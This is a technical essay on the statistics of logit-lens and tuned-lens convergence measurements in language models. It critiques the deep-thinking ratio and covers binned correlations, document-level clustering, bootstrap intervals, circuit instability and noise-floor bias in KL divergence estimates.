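Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, turned settling depths into a score for a whole response. They studied reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and wanted a better measure of effort than the number of tokens. For each token t in a response, they decode every layer with the logit lens and compute D(t, l), the JSD between the prediction after layer l and the final prediction. The score follows in three steps, where L is the number of layers:

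M(t, l) = the smallest of D(t, 1), …, D(t, l)

c(t) = smallest l with M(t, l) ≤ g

deep-thinking ratio = share of tokens with c(t) ≥ ρL (rounded up).

The threshold g is 0.5 and the depth fraction ρ is 0.85. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, has 36 layers, so a token counts as "deep-thinking" if its settling depth is 31 or more.

Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B (each at three levels of reasoning effort), DeepSeek-R1-70B, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The questions came from three mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and from GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. The models answered each question 25 times. For each of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, they sorted the responses into five equal bins by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the bins.

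They report an average correlation of 0.687, although the 32 listed values average 0.683. The best confidence measure, self-certainty, averaged 0.605. It is the average KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the model's final prediction, so it needs no intermediate layers. Response length had an average correlation of −0.594, so shorter responses were more often correct.

### What the ratio counts as settled

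Chen and colleagues introduce the running minimum, M, to enforce what they call a strict notion of settling, but it has no effect on c(t). M first reaches the threshold at the same layer as D, so c(t) is the first layer where D reaches the threshold, even if D later rises above it. In the five-layer example, the running minimum is 0.9, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0, which gives layer 2. A test for lasting settlement would instead use the largest divergence from each layer onward, which is 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 and 0 and gives layer 4.

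The plain-language summary of *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes deep-thinking tokens as those that the model keeps revising through all its stages. The ratio leaves out some of these tokens, because a prediction that comes close to the final output at layer 10, moves away and returns at layer 34 counts as settled at layer 10. It also includes tokens whose predictions may not have been revised at all. If the logit lens can't decode a state until layer 32, the token counts as deep-thinking, even if the network had determined its prediction much earlier. Requiring the prediction to stay close would correct the omissions but not this second error. It could only raise each response's ratio, and Chen and colleagues don't report how much it would change the ranking of responses.

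How strict the threshold is depends on the base of the logarithm, which Chen and colleagues don't state. The JSD can't exceed 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, so a threshold of 0.5 is 72 percent of the maximum in nats and half of it in bits. Their sensitivity test includes a threshold of 0.75. In nats, every token would meet that threshold at layer 1, and every response would have a ratio of zero. They report a positive trend at 0.75, so they must have used bits. A reimplementation that uses natural logarithms, the default in most software, needs a threshold of 0.35 to match theirs of 0.5.

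Even in bits, a threshold of 0.5 is loose, because a prediction can count as settled while the layer still clearly favors a different token. Suppose the final prediction gives "stove" a probability of 1. A layer's prediction then meets the threshold once it gives "stove" about 0.29, even if it gives the other 0.71 to "table". The required probability is 0.58 for a threshold of 0.25 bits, 0.10 for 0.75 bits, and 0.12 for 0.5 nats.

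The depth fraction is also ambiguous. For a model with 36 layers, the equation starts the late band at ρL, which is layer 31, but the pseudocode starts it at (1 − ρ)L, which is layer 6. Chen and colleagues say in discussing their sensitivity test that a lower ρ narrows the band, which fits the pseudocode. But the ratios of 14 and 19 percent in two example responses fit the equation better, because the logit lens rarely comes close to the final output in the first five layers. The formula for decoding a layer also omits the final normalization, which would affect the sharpness of each prediction if the code omits it too.

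### Correlations over five points

Each of the 32 correlations is calculated from five points, one per bin, so it must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The deep-thinking ratio exceeds that threshold in 12 cases, while chance alone would produce one or two. Since 30 of the 32 correlations are also positive, an association with accuracy is likely, even though the cases share models and questions.

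The evidence that the ratio is better than self-certainty is much weaker. Self-certainty passes the same mark in 11 cases, and the ratio has the higher correlation in 20 of the 32. The whole difference in the averages comes from two cases, DeepSeek-R1-70B on GPQA-Diamond and GPT-OSS-20B at low effort on HMMT 2025, where self-certainty had correlations of about −0.5. Without them, the averages are 0.676 for the ratio and 0.680 for self-certainty. Leaving out self-certainty's worst cases isn't a fair way to judge it, but the ratio's advantage in the averages isn't secure if it depends on ten points.

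Chen and colleagues tested other thresholds and depth fractions on one case, GPT-OSS-20B at high effort on GPQA-Diamond. The trend stayed positive for depth fractions from 0.8 to 0.95, but was flatter at a threshold of 0.25. This case has a correlation of 0.992 at the standard settings, the highest of all 32, so the test provides little evidence about cases where the association was already weak.

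The choice of measure had a larger effect. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, replacing the JSD with the KL divergence changed the correlation from 0.869 to −0.698 on AIME 2025, and from 0.895 to 0.409 on HMMT 2025. Chen and colleagues suggest that the KL divergence becomes artificially small when an early layer's prediction is flat. But they measure the divergence from the final prediction to the layer's, and in that direction a flat prediction normally gives a large value. A more likely explanation is that they kept the threshold at 0.5, which is much stricter for the KL divergence. If the final prediction is certain of "stove", the layer must give "stove" a probability of at least 0.71 to meet that threshold, compared with 0.29 for the JSD. The test therefore changed both the measure and the strictness of the criterion, and either could have reversed the result.

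Length may also account for part of the association. Chen and colleagues show two responses to the same AIME problem, a correct one of 3,725 tokens with a ratio of 19.0 percent and an incorrect one of 27,724 tokens with a ratio of 13.9 percent. The incorrect response contains about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens, compared with about 710 in the correct one, so if these tokens measure effort, the model put over five times as much into the wrong answer. When GPT-OSS-120B ran at higher effort levels, its ratio fell while its accuracy rose, and Chen and colleagues caution that the ratio may not be comparable across models or modes. They don't test whether the ratio still predicts accuracy among responses of similar length.

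They also used the ratio to choose which responses to finish. For each question, they started 48 responses, continued only the half with the highest ratios in the first 50 tokens, and took a majority vote among those. With GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, this matched or beat a vote over all 48 on every benchmark, with about half the computation. On AIME 2025, accuracy was 94.7 percent, compared with 92.7 for the full vote. That gain is less than one question out of the benchmark's 30, and in another comparison in the same paper, the full vote's accuracy is 90.0 percent.

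Measuring the ratio on the first fifty tokens worked about as well as measuring it on the complete response, which can run to thousands of tokens. This saves computation, but it fits poorly with the idea that the ratio measures effort on the hard steps, since fifty tokens cover little more than the opening. The useful signal may be in how a response begins.

### A related test on individual responses

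No direct replication of the deep-thinking ratio seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest independent test is by Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*. They decode every fourth layer of a 28-layer model with the logit lens and record the first of these layers where the entropy is at most 0.25 nats. A response's "collapse depth" is the average of this depth over the response, divided by 28.

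Collapse depth is also the first layer to cross a threshold, but the threshold is on confidence instead of closeness to the final prediction, so a layer that is confident in the wrong token meets it. If no layer meets it for a token, that token gets the maximum depth of 28. A high collapse depth can therefore mean that predictions became confident late or that the final output was uncertain.

Meng and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy rose steadily with collapse depth, from 17 percent in the lowest bin to 41 percent in the highest. But for individual answers, the rank correlation between collapse depth and correctness was only about 0.15. A randomly chosen correct answer had a greater collapse depth than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Meng and colleagues call this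 near chance and attribute its statistical significance to the sample size of 8,000 answers.

Both descriptions are accurate, because averaging within bins removes nearly all the variation between individual answers. Suppose five equal bins have accuracies of 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 percent. Bin number then has a correlation of exactly 1 with average accuracy but only 0.14 with the correctness of individual answers. A correlation near 0.7 over five bins can therefore occur even when the ratio is a poor predictor of whether any one response is correct.

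Collapse depth can still be useful even though it is a weak signal. Meng and colleagues added it to a sampling method that repeatedly revises an answer, mainly to choose between answers of similar likelihood. Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks, by a median of about four points. This supports Chen and colleagues' finding that later settling is associated with correct answers, but it doesn't show that the association is as strong as their binned correlations suggest.

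### Smooth averages of abrupt changes

Averaging the divergence curves across inputs can hide how abruptly each input changes. Suppose a ten-layer network processes ten inputs. Each has a divergence of 1 until its prediction changes and 0 from then on, and the change comes at layer 1 for the first input, layer 2 for the second, and so on. The averaged curve falls evenly from 0.9 at layer 1 to 0 at layer 10, although no input changed gradually.

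Any threshold strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same individual depths, which average 5.5. But on the averaged curve, a threshold of 0.9 gives layer 1, 0.5 gives layer 5, and 0.1 gives layer 9. A researcher who reads the depth from the averaged curve can therefore get almost any layer in this network by changing the threshold.

A sharp drop in an average is more informative, because it requires many inputs to change at the same layer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, found such a drop in Qwen3-4B. They ran four models on 100 four-option questions from each of four datasets and used the logit lens to track the average rank of each model's final answer across layers. Random ordering would give an average of 2.5. On QASC, a set of science questions, the average for Qwen3-4B fell from 2.31 to 1.04 at layer 25, which means the final answer already ranked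 first on at least 96 of the 100 questions.

They define the "hard decision layer" as the layer with the steepest drop in average rank. Even a curve that declines gradually has such a layer. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions, the steepest drop was at layer 18 and lowered the average rank only from 2.35 to 1.42. Accuracy then rose from 59 to 74 percent over the remaining layers, so many answers changed after layer 18.

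Even the sharp drop in Qwen3-4B may not mark the layer where the network determines its answer. The drop occurred at layer 25 on all four datasets and stayed there after fine-tuning. If the network only converts its answers at that layer into a form the unembedding can decode, the logit lens would show the same synchronized jump regardless of when each answer was computed. Repeating the measurement with a tuned lens could help test this, since a readable answer at earlier layers would point to a change of format.

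Plotting the share of inputs that have settled by each layer distinguishes gradual from abrupt change better than an averaged curve does. Suppose ten other inputs all decline evenly from 0.9 to 0. Their average is the same as that of the ten abrupt ones, but with a threshold of 0.5, all ten settle at layer 5, so the share jumps from 0 to 100 percent there. For the abrupt inputs, the share rises by 10 percentage points per layer. The deep-thinking ratio can be read from one point on such a plot. For a 36-layer model, it is the share of tokens that have not crossed the threshold by layer 30.

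## Which inputs and how many: sample size and variance

Researchers usually use a convergence curve averaged over a sample of inputs to estimate how a network handles a larger population, such as English text or exam questions. The estimate can be wrong because the sample is too small or because its mix of inputs differs from the population's. Collecting more inputs of the same kind helps only with the first problem.

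### Easy words and hard words

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that function words such as "the" tend to settle many layers earlier than nouns, verbs and adjectives, so the average depth depends on the mix of words in the text. If 60 percent of a text's tokens settle at layer 5 and the rest at layer 20, the average depth is 11. If the proportions are reversed, it is 14. The averages for two texts can therefore differ by three layers even if each kind of word settles at the same depth in both.

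The study gave each model 100,000 text openings for each of six word categories, enough to measure each category precisely. But an average that weights the six equally would not describe any real text. At layer 10, top-1 agreement was almost twice as high for function words and punctuation as for content words.

Each opening was an English Wikipedia paragraph cut at a random point, and the study decoded only the prediction at the cut. Some openings were two words long, such as "Volume production", and others ran to several sentences. The amount of text before a token also matters, because the network has little context after two words. An average over short excerpts describes a different population from an average over long documents, even when the texts come from the same source.

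Filtering inputs by whether the network succeeds on them can also change the result. The study's main analysis of factual questions included only those the model answered correctly. Among these, the first token of a multi-token answer became the top prediction at about layer 25 in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, while single-token answers did so at about layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama. Among incorrect answers, multi-token ones did not take more layers on average. The claim that longer answers need more depth therefore holds only for facts the model knows.

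The filter also gives each model its own set of questions, with 1,385 single-token-answer questions for GPT-2 XL and 1,868 for Llama3-8B. If the additional questions are harder, they could raise Llama3-8B's average depth. A fair comparison would use only questions that both models answered correctly.

### Whether the model or the lens is guessing

The same study argues that early layers make statistical guesses that later layers refine. The ten most common tokens account for about a quarter of the Wikipedia text and about a third of Pythia-6.9B's final predictions, but they dominate the tuned lens's top predictions in early layers. A token outside the thousand most common was the top prediction for only about 10 percent of openings in early layers, but for roughly four times as many at the end.

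Most of these early predictions differ from the final ones, including nearly all of those outside the top thousand. The study calls the share that differ the "flip rate". This rate can be high even if the network doesn't revise anything. A readout that predicted the same common token on every input would also have a flip rate of at least two thirds, because the ten common tokens together make up only a third of the final predictions.

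The logit lens shows the opposite pattern, with mostly less common tokens in early layers, so the guesses might come from the tuned lens rather than the model. The study reports three checks of this possibility.

The study compared each token's average probability at each layer with its average final probability. The tuned lens matched the final averages, while the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability in early layers. The study concludes that the tuned lens doesn't favor common tokens. However, a readout that ignores the layer and always outputs the average final prediction would pass this test perfectly, even though its top prediction would be a common token every time.

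The study also points out that every layer's translator has the same training objective, so a bias from training should appear at all layers, but the pattern appears only in early ones. This is a good argument only against a bias that doesn't depend on the state. A trained readout predicts common tokens by default only where the state gives it little information, which would also produce the pattern in early layers alone.

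In the most informative check, the study trained a new lens for Pythia-6.9B in which the word "the" contributed a thousand times less to the loss than usual. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in early layers, so its prominence doesn't depend on how often training corrected the lens on that word. A general preference for common tokens could still explain the result. The translator's constant vector shifts the logits of many tokens at once, so training on other common words may have also raised the logit for "the".

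These checks support a narrower conclusion than the study's. An affine readout of an early state often can't do better than predicting a common token. This doesn't show that the network itself predicts that token, since the model doesn't output a word at layer 1.

The study's better evidence about the middle layers comes from an experiment that doesn't depend on a lens. While a model answered a multiple-choice question with options A to D, the researchers replaced its state at the answer position with one from a question about whether a text was positive or negative. The model still answered with one of the four letters when they replaced the state in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they replaced it in a later one. In three of the four models, this change came at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. The exception was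 Llama3-8B, where the lens also ranked invalid options such as "neutral" highly.

### Rare words in a copying task

In ordinary text, rare tokens also tend to be content words and hard to predict, so it is difficult to tell which property delays convergence. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a copying task that varies mainly token frequency. Each input contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, after which the model should predict the target.

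All the words in an input come from the same frequency band. There are four bands of 703 words each, and the researchers matched them for word length and excluded capitalized words. They generated 1,500 inputs per band and repeated this with three independent draws of words. In all five Pythia models they tested, predictions in the rarest band converged later than those in the most common one:

| Model | Delay with the logit lens (share of depth) | Delay with the tuned lens (share of depth) | Ratio of tuned to logit |
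|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8.8% | 7.3% | 0.83 |
| Pythia-160M | 7.6% | 5.5% | 0.73 |
| Pythia-410M | 15.1% | 15.2% | 1.01 |
| Pythia-1B | 11.1% | 13.8% | 1.25 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 27.7% | 20.9% | 0.76 |

In the 24-layer Pythia-1.4B, the delay is about seven layers with the logit lens and five with the tuned lens. Lower confidence in rare words can't easily explain the delay, because the model's final probability for the correct word was 0.55 or 0.56 in every band. In Pythia-70M, that probability ranged from 0.10 to 0.30, so confidence may have contributed there.

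Agreement between the lenses makes it less likely that mismatched coordinates cause the delay, since the tuned lens corrects for many of those mismatches. But both lenses may be biased toward common tokens. In GPT-2 small, the final normalization gives common tokens a constant bonus, and a similar bonus in Pythia would delay rare words under both lenses. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained their tuned lenses on random token sequences, which may also have affected their performance on the copying task.

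The effect of word frequency is consistent in direction, but its size varies about fourfold between models. Comparing technical writing with everyday conversation could therefore show a difference of several layers caused only by word frequency. Reporting separate averages for common and rare tokens would reveal this, and readers could reweight those averages for other kinds of text.

### How precise an average is

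Even with the right mix of inputs, a different sample would give a slightly different average. The standard error measures how much the average would typically vary from sample to sample. For n independent tokens whose divergences have a standard deviation s,

standard error = s / √n.

An interval of about two standard errors on either side of the sample average contains the population average in roughly 95 percent of samples. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tokens.

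This rule is less reliable when a few values are very large, as is common with the KL divergence. Suppose that at some layer, 95 percent of tokens have a divergence of 0.2 nats and the other 5 percent have a divergence of 8. The mean is 0.59 nats and the standard deviation is 1.7. A sample of 20 independent tokens has a 36 percent chance of containing none of the large values. The sample mean is then 0.2 and the estimated standard error is zero, so the estimate looks precise even though it is only about a third of the true mean.

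The median in this example is 0.2 nats. It is much more stable than the mean, but it would be the same whether the large values were 2 or 20. *Surrogate Fidelity* uses medians for its logit-lens curves. It measured five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 500 questions from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The median divergence fell below 0.1 nats only in the last one to three layers of each model. At the layer where the median reaches 0.1, half of the prompts are still at or above that value. The study also decoded only the position where the answer begins, so the result doesn't show at which layer predictions settle for positions within the passage.

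Unlike medians, means can be combined across groups. A researcher who knows the mean for function words and the mean for content words can calculate the overall mean for any mix of the two. Plotting both the mean and the median shows whether a small share of tokens keeps the mean high.

Researchers must also choose whether to average over all tokens, which gives long documents more weight, or to average the document averages, which gives each document the same weight. A similar choice affects ordinary benchmark scores. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model's score on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, changes by several percentage points depending on whether questions or subjects have equal weight.

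### Tokens from the same document

The formula for the standard error assumes independent tokens, but tokens in the same document share a topic, an author and a style. Most tokens may settle early in a repetitive document and late in one full of unusual names. A thousand tokens from one document therefore give less information about text in general than a thousand tokens from a thousand documents.

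Take 100 documents of 200 tokens each, with a standard deviation of 2 nats across tokens. With 20,000 independent tokens, the standard error would be 2/√20,000, or 0.014 nats. Now suppose that the divergences of two tokens from the same document have a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice in a plot. With m for the number of tokens per document and r for this correlation,

standard error = (s / √n) · √(1 + (m − 1) · r).

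The expression under the second square root is 1 + 199 · 0.05, or 10.95. The standard error is therefore 0.047 nats, more than three times the first figure. The 20,000 tokens give only as much precision as about 1,800 independent ones.

The correlation has such a large effect because each document has 19,900 pairs of tokens, and every pair adds a little to the variance of the document's average. Document averages have a standard deviation of 0.47 nats, compared with 0.14 if the tokens were independent. Researchers can get a correct standard error without estimating r by treating each document's average as one observation and dividing 0.47 by the square root of 100.

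With the same standard deviation and correlation, different ways of collecting tokens give very different precision:

| Documents | Tokens per document | Total tokens | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 0.047 nats |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.045 nats |
| 500 | 200 | 100,000 | 0.021 nats |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 0.020 nats |

Using five times as many tokens from the same 100 documents barely reduces the standard error, and no number of tokens from those documents would bring it below 0.0447 nats. Spreading the original 20,000 tokens over 1,000 documents more than halves the standard error. But taking only the first 20 tokens of each document would restrict the estimate to positions with little context. Sampling random positions from complete documents avoids this, although the network then has to process much more text. In real text, nearby tokens are probably more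 alike than distant ones, so positions that are far apart should also give more information.

The relevant sample size is the number of independent units, which aren't always documents. The protein study by Siji and colleagues evaluated its lenses on 40 proteins, so its curves are based on at most 40 independent units, however many amino acids the proteins contain. Meng and colleagues' 8,000 answers came from 500 mathematics problems. Wikipedia paragraphs from the same article are also related, even when each contributes only one token.

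### Resampling whole documents

For a median, a settling depth or a correlation, there is no comparably simple formula. The cluster bootstrap works for all of them. It treats the sample as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from it, always taking whole documents. For 100 documents, the steps are:

1. Run the network once and store the divergence of every token at every layer.
2. Draw 100 documents at random from the original 100, with replacement. Some will appear more than once, and about 37 won't appear at all.
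3. Take every token from each drawn document, counting a document twice if it appears twice, and recompute the curve or the settling depth.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times.
5. Sort the results and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent as the confidence interval.

The procedure takes little compute because only the first step runs the network. Within each repetition, every layer should use the same sample of documents, because errors at neighboring layers tend to have the same sign and drawing separate samples for each layer would lose that correlation.

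*Surrogate Fidelity* used this method to compare the logit lens with a tuned lens. For each of 100 BoolQ prompts, it deleted one segment of text at a time and measured how the model's preference between the two answers changed at each layer. It then calculated how well the changes in one model predicted those in another. The prompts had 569 segments in total, and it resampled the prompts 1,000 times, keeping each prompt's segments together.

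In another analysis, the same study resampled 2,105 prompt-segment pairs individually, although they came from only 500 prompts. It reports confidence intervals of at most ±0.05 for the squared correlation between models. These intervals are probably too narrow, because pairs from the same prompt are not independent. Each pair's score change is the difference between the score without that segment and the prompt's original score, which all of the prompt's pairs share.

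The cluster bootstrap only resamples documents already in the sample, so it underestimates the uncertainty if rare documents missing from the sample behave very differently. It is also unreliable with few documents, which is a problem for results based on ten examples, such as those of a Llama study discussed later.

### Comparing layers or models on the same tokens

A difference between two layers can be much more certain than the value at either one. Suppose the divergences at layers 20 and 21 each have a standard deviation of 2 nats across tokens, with a correlation of 0.95 because tokens that are far from the final prediction at one layer are usually far from it at the next. If a researcher measures both layers on the same tokens, the differences have a standard deviation of only

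√(2² + 2² − 2 · 0.95 · 2 · 2) = 0.63 nats.

If the differences are as correlated within documents as the divergences are, the standard error of the average difference is 0.015 nats for the 100 documents above. It would be 0.066 nats if each layer were measured on a separate sample of the same size. A drop of 0.05 nats between the layers would therefore be detectable only if both layers were measured on the same tokens.

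For the same reason, overlapping error bars don't show that two layers or two models are indistinguishable. In this example, each layer's 95 percent interval is about ±0.09 nats, so the intervals overlap almost completely, even though the drop is more than three standard errors. A researcher should instead calculate the difference for each token and bootstrap the average difference over documents.

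Pairing also removes differences in the mix of inputs. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* does not pair its averages for three-token answers, in which the first token settled latest and the third earliest. In Pythia-6.9B, the averages for the first, second and third tokens came from 409, 846 and 924 prompts, so some of the difference could come from different facts. The gaps of seven or eight layers are large enough that a paired comparison would probably show the same order, but the size of the gaps might change.

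Models with different vocabularies divide a text into different tokens, so a researcher can't always pair their results token by token. If both models process the same documents, the researcher can pair the results by document instead. Dividing each document's total divergence by its length in bytes, as Belrose and colleagues did for fine-tuned models, puts both models' results in the same unit.

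### Variation that more text does not reduce

A confidence interval covers only the variation that the resampling reproduces. Biderman and colleagues note, for example, that the bootstrap in their evaluation software estimates how much a model's score would change with new questions of the same kind, not how much it would change if the model answered the same questions again. They recommend reporting the sources of variance as well as the score.

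For a convergence curve on a fixed text, running the same model and lens again gives the same result, apart from small numerical errors. If the model writes the text itself by random sampling, each run produces a new text, and that adds variation. Training the lens again may also change the curve, as may training the model again from a different random start. With K documents, R trained lenses for each of M trained models, and V for the variance from each source, the variance of the overall average is roughly

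V(documents) / K + V(lens) / (M · R) + V(model) / M.

Using more documents reduces only the error from document sampling. Suppose the documents contribute a standard error of 0.047 nats, lens training contributes 0.03, and model training contributes 0.10. The combined standard error is 0.11, and using 10,000 documents instead of 100 lowers it only to 0.10. A researcher with one model and one lens can't estimate the error from lens training or model training.

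*Surrogate Fidelity* used a single training run for its tuned-lens comparison, so its 1,000 resamples show how the result depends on the prompts, but not whether another training run would give the same curves. A researcher could measure the variation between training runs by training several lenses on different texts and applying them all to the same evaluation tokens. The logit lens has no such variation because it has nothing to train, but it is more biased.

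Whether variation between training runs matters depends on the claim. A claim that Pythia-410M settles by a certain layer is about one trained model, and a new training run would produce a different one. If the claim is about models of that design, the sample size is the number of trained models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that for claims about language models in general, it is unclear what a representative sample of models would be.

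Trott compared nine training runs of each of four Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, and measured how strongly attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer, attend to the immediately preceding token. Heads that do this emerged after about 1,000 training steps in all four models, and a single curve based on training step explained 95 percent of the variation in the strongest head's attention. The positions of these heads varied considerably more, both between training runs and especially between models of different sizes.

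This finding is about attention heads rather than predictions, so it doesn't show how much convergence curves vary. But it is a reason not to assume that a result about a particular layer will hold in another training run. In image networks, though, Baldock and colleagues found that the prediction depths of individual images were highly consistent across runs. Similar tests on language models would show whether a difference of two or three layers between models is larger than the difference between two runs of the same model.

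### What unstable circuits imply for convergence curves

The clearest evidence of how much results can change under resampling comes from research on circuits, a neighboring field. A circuit is a small set of a network's components and connections that together produce a particular behavior. To find one, researchers typically score each connection by how much the output changes when they replace the value it carries with the value from an altered input. They then average the scores over a dataset and select the most important connections.

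In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested this on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were choosing the right name in a short story, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year. For each task, they created 100 datasets by resampling the original inputs with replacement and repeated the whole search on each.

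Circuits were compared by their Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The average across models and tasks was 0.561, which means that two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. The index varied widely. GPT-2 small gave the same circuit every time on verb agreement, while Llama-3.2-1B averaged 0.39 on the name task.

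Circuits from newly generated datasets had an average overlap of 0.790, compared with 0.561 for circuits from resampled data, and circuits from paraphrased prompts averaged 0.799. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism may be more robust to changes in the prompts than the specific connections are to sampling noise. But resampling with replacement is supposed to imitate drawing a new dataset of the same size, so resampled and new datasets should give similar averages. On the name task with Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits also disagreed with the full model on 66 percent of inputs after resampling, but on 15 percent with new datasets. The datasets probably differed in some other way, such as their size or source, so the 0.561 average may overstate the effect of sampling alone.

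Some of the instability comes from real variation between inputs. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score across inputs was often about half its mean. When the scores were computed with a fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 independent inputs gives a standard error of 5 percent of the mean.

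The selection step turns such small errors into different circuits. Suppose two connections have true average scores of 1.00 and 0.98, each measured with an independent error of 0.05. They will appear in the wrong order in about 39 percent of samples, so if the circuit has room for only one of them, it will often include the wrong one. A network with tens of thousands of connections can have many such near ties.

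A convergence curve is an average over inputs at each layer, with no selection step, so a slightly different sample gives a slightly different curve. The figure of 0.561 therefore doesn't apply to convergence curves, and neither does the minimum overlap of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest for calling a circuit stable.

Different circuits may also perform the same task. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for their copying task, and the connections in them varied with the frequency band and the draw. But connections found for one band also helped on the others, and in the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The list of connections can therefore change even if the network forms its predictions in the same way.

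The effect of choosing one item from many similar ones does carry over. Settling depth and the layer where a curve falls most steeply are both such choices. Near the threshold, the uncertainty of a settling depth read from an averaged curve is roughly the curve's standard error divided by its slope. With a standard error of 0.047 nats, the depth is uncertain by about a tenth of a layer if the curve falls by 0.5 nats per layer, but by about nine layers if it falls by only 0.005 nats per layer.

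The choice of method matters as well as the sample. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the circuit search on the instruction-tuned Llama model, using the same data for the task about years. Overlap with the most typical of the seven circuits was as low as 0.086. For a convergence curve, the equivalent choices are the lens, the measure and the threshold. A bootstrap over documents does not account for variation from these choices.

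## Noise and bias within each measurement

Some errors push the divergence in the same direction on every input, so a larger sample doesn't remove them and a bootstrap over documents doesn't reveal them. Random noise has this effect because a KL divergence can't be negative.

In the kettle example, the final prediction assigns probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to "stove", "table" and "floor". Suppose a layer already holds exactly this prediction, but the readout adds an error of 0.5 to the "stove" logit on half of all inputs and −0.5 on the other half. The errors average to zero, but the divergence is 0.026 nats when the error is positive and 0.029 nats when it is negative. The average divergence therefore stays near 0.028 nats however many inputs the researcher uses.

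### The noise floor

Let e(v) be the error in the layer's logit for token v. If the layer's logits would otherwise match the final ones, then

KL(p ‖ q) = log( Σ p(v) · exp(e(v)) ) − Σ p(v) · e(v).

When the errors are small, the terms proportional to e(v) cancel and mainly the squared terms remain:

KL(p ‖ q) ≈ ½ · [ Σ p(v) · e(v)² − ( Σ p(v) · e(v) )² ].

The expression in brackets is the variance of the errors across tokens, with each token weighted by its probability. An error that raises every logit equally therefore has no effect. If the errors are independent, average to zero and have variance s², the first term in the brackets averages s² and the second averages s² · Σ p(v)². The expected divergence is about

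noise floor = s² · (1 − Σ p(v)²) / 2.

The noise floor is the divergence a researcher would measure even if the layer already held the final prediction. In the kettle example, Σ p(v)² is 0.51, so errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 on all three logits give a floor of 0.061 nats. Halving the errors cuts the floor to a quarter of that, 0.015 nats. If the layer's prediction still differs from the final one, noise raises the expected divergence by a similar amount, calculated with the layer's probabilities in place of p.

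The floor depends on how confident the prediction is. With the same errors, it is about 0.125 nats when the probability is spread thinly over thousands of tokens, but only 0.0025 nats when one token has a probability of 0.99. With a threshold of 0.05 nats, most of the spread-out predictions would never count as settled. A researcher could then conclude that uncertain predictions need more layers, even though the readout was equally noisy for both kinds of prediction.

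### Exact sums and counted tokens

When both distributions are available, summing over all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary gives the KL divergence at that position without sampling error. Sampling error matters when a researcher has only counts, for example from a model that returns text without probabilities or from a tally of each layer's top guesses.

Suppose a researcher draws n tokens from p and records each token's share of the draws, f(v). The shares differ slightly from the true probabilities, with a variance of p(v) · (1 − p(v)) / n. For small differences, the divergence from the shares to p is about half the sum of (f(v) − p(v))² / p(v). With K possible outcomes, this averages

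½ · Σ (1 − p(v)) / n = (K − 1) / (2n).

With 1,000 outcomes and 10,000 draws from p itself, the bias is about 0.05 nats. Comparing two sets of 10,000 draws from the same distribution gives about 0.1 nats. The formula assumes each outcome is expected to appear at least several times, so it overstates the bias for a full vocabulary, where most tokens are too rare to appear at all.

The bias matters most when the true divergence is small. Belrose and colleagues evaluated their lenses on 16.4 million tokens. If they had estimated average predictions by counting that many sampled tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the estimated divergence would have been biased by up to 0.002 bits. That is negligible compared with the logit lens's bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B, but it is about a third of the 0.0068 bits they found between two Pythia models. They avoided most of this error by averaging full probability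 distributions.

The bias largely cancels when comparing layers only if every layer has the same number of draws and spreads its predictions over a similar number of tokens. It remains if early layers spread theirs over many more tokens than late ones. A curve computed from the full distributions at each position doesn't have this problem.

### Sampling tokens and whole texts

Another way to estimate the KL divergence is to draw tokens from the final prediction and average log(p(v) / q(v)) over them. This Monte Carlo estimate is unbiased, unlike the estimate from counts, because individual results can be negative.

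In the kettle example, layer 20 gives "stove", "table" and "floor" probabilities of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, and the true divergence is 0.47 nats. An estimate from a single draw is 1.14 nats if the token is "stove" and −0.86 nats if it is "table" or "floor", so a third of these estimates are negative. Their standard deviation is 0.94 nats, twice the true divergence. Replacing negative estimates with zero would bias the average upward, to 0.76 nats.

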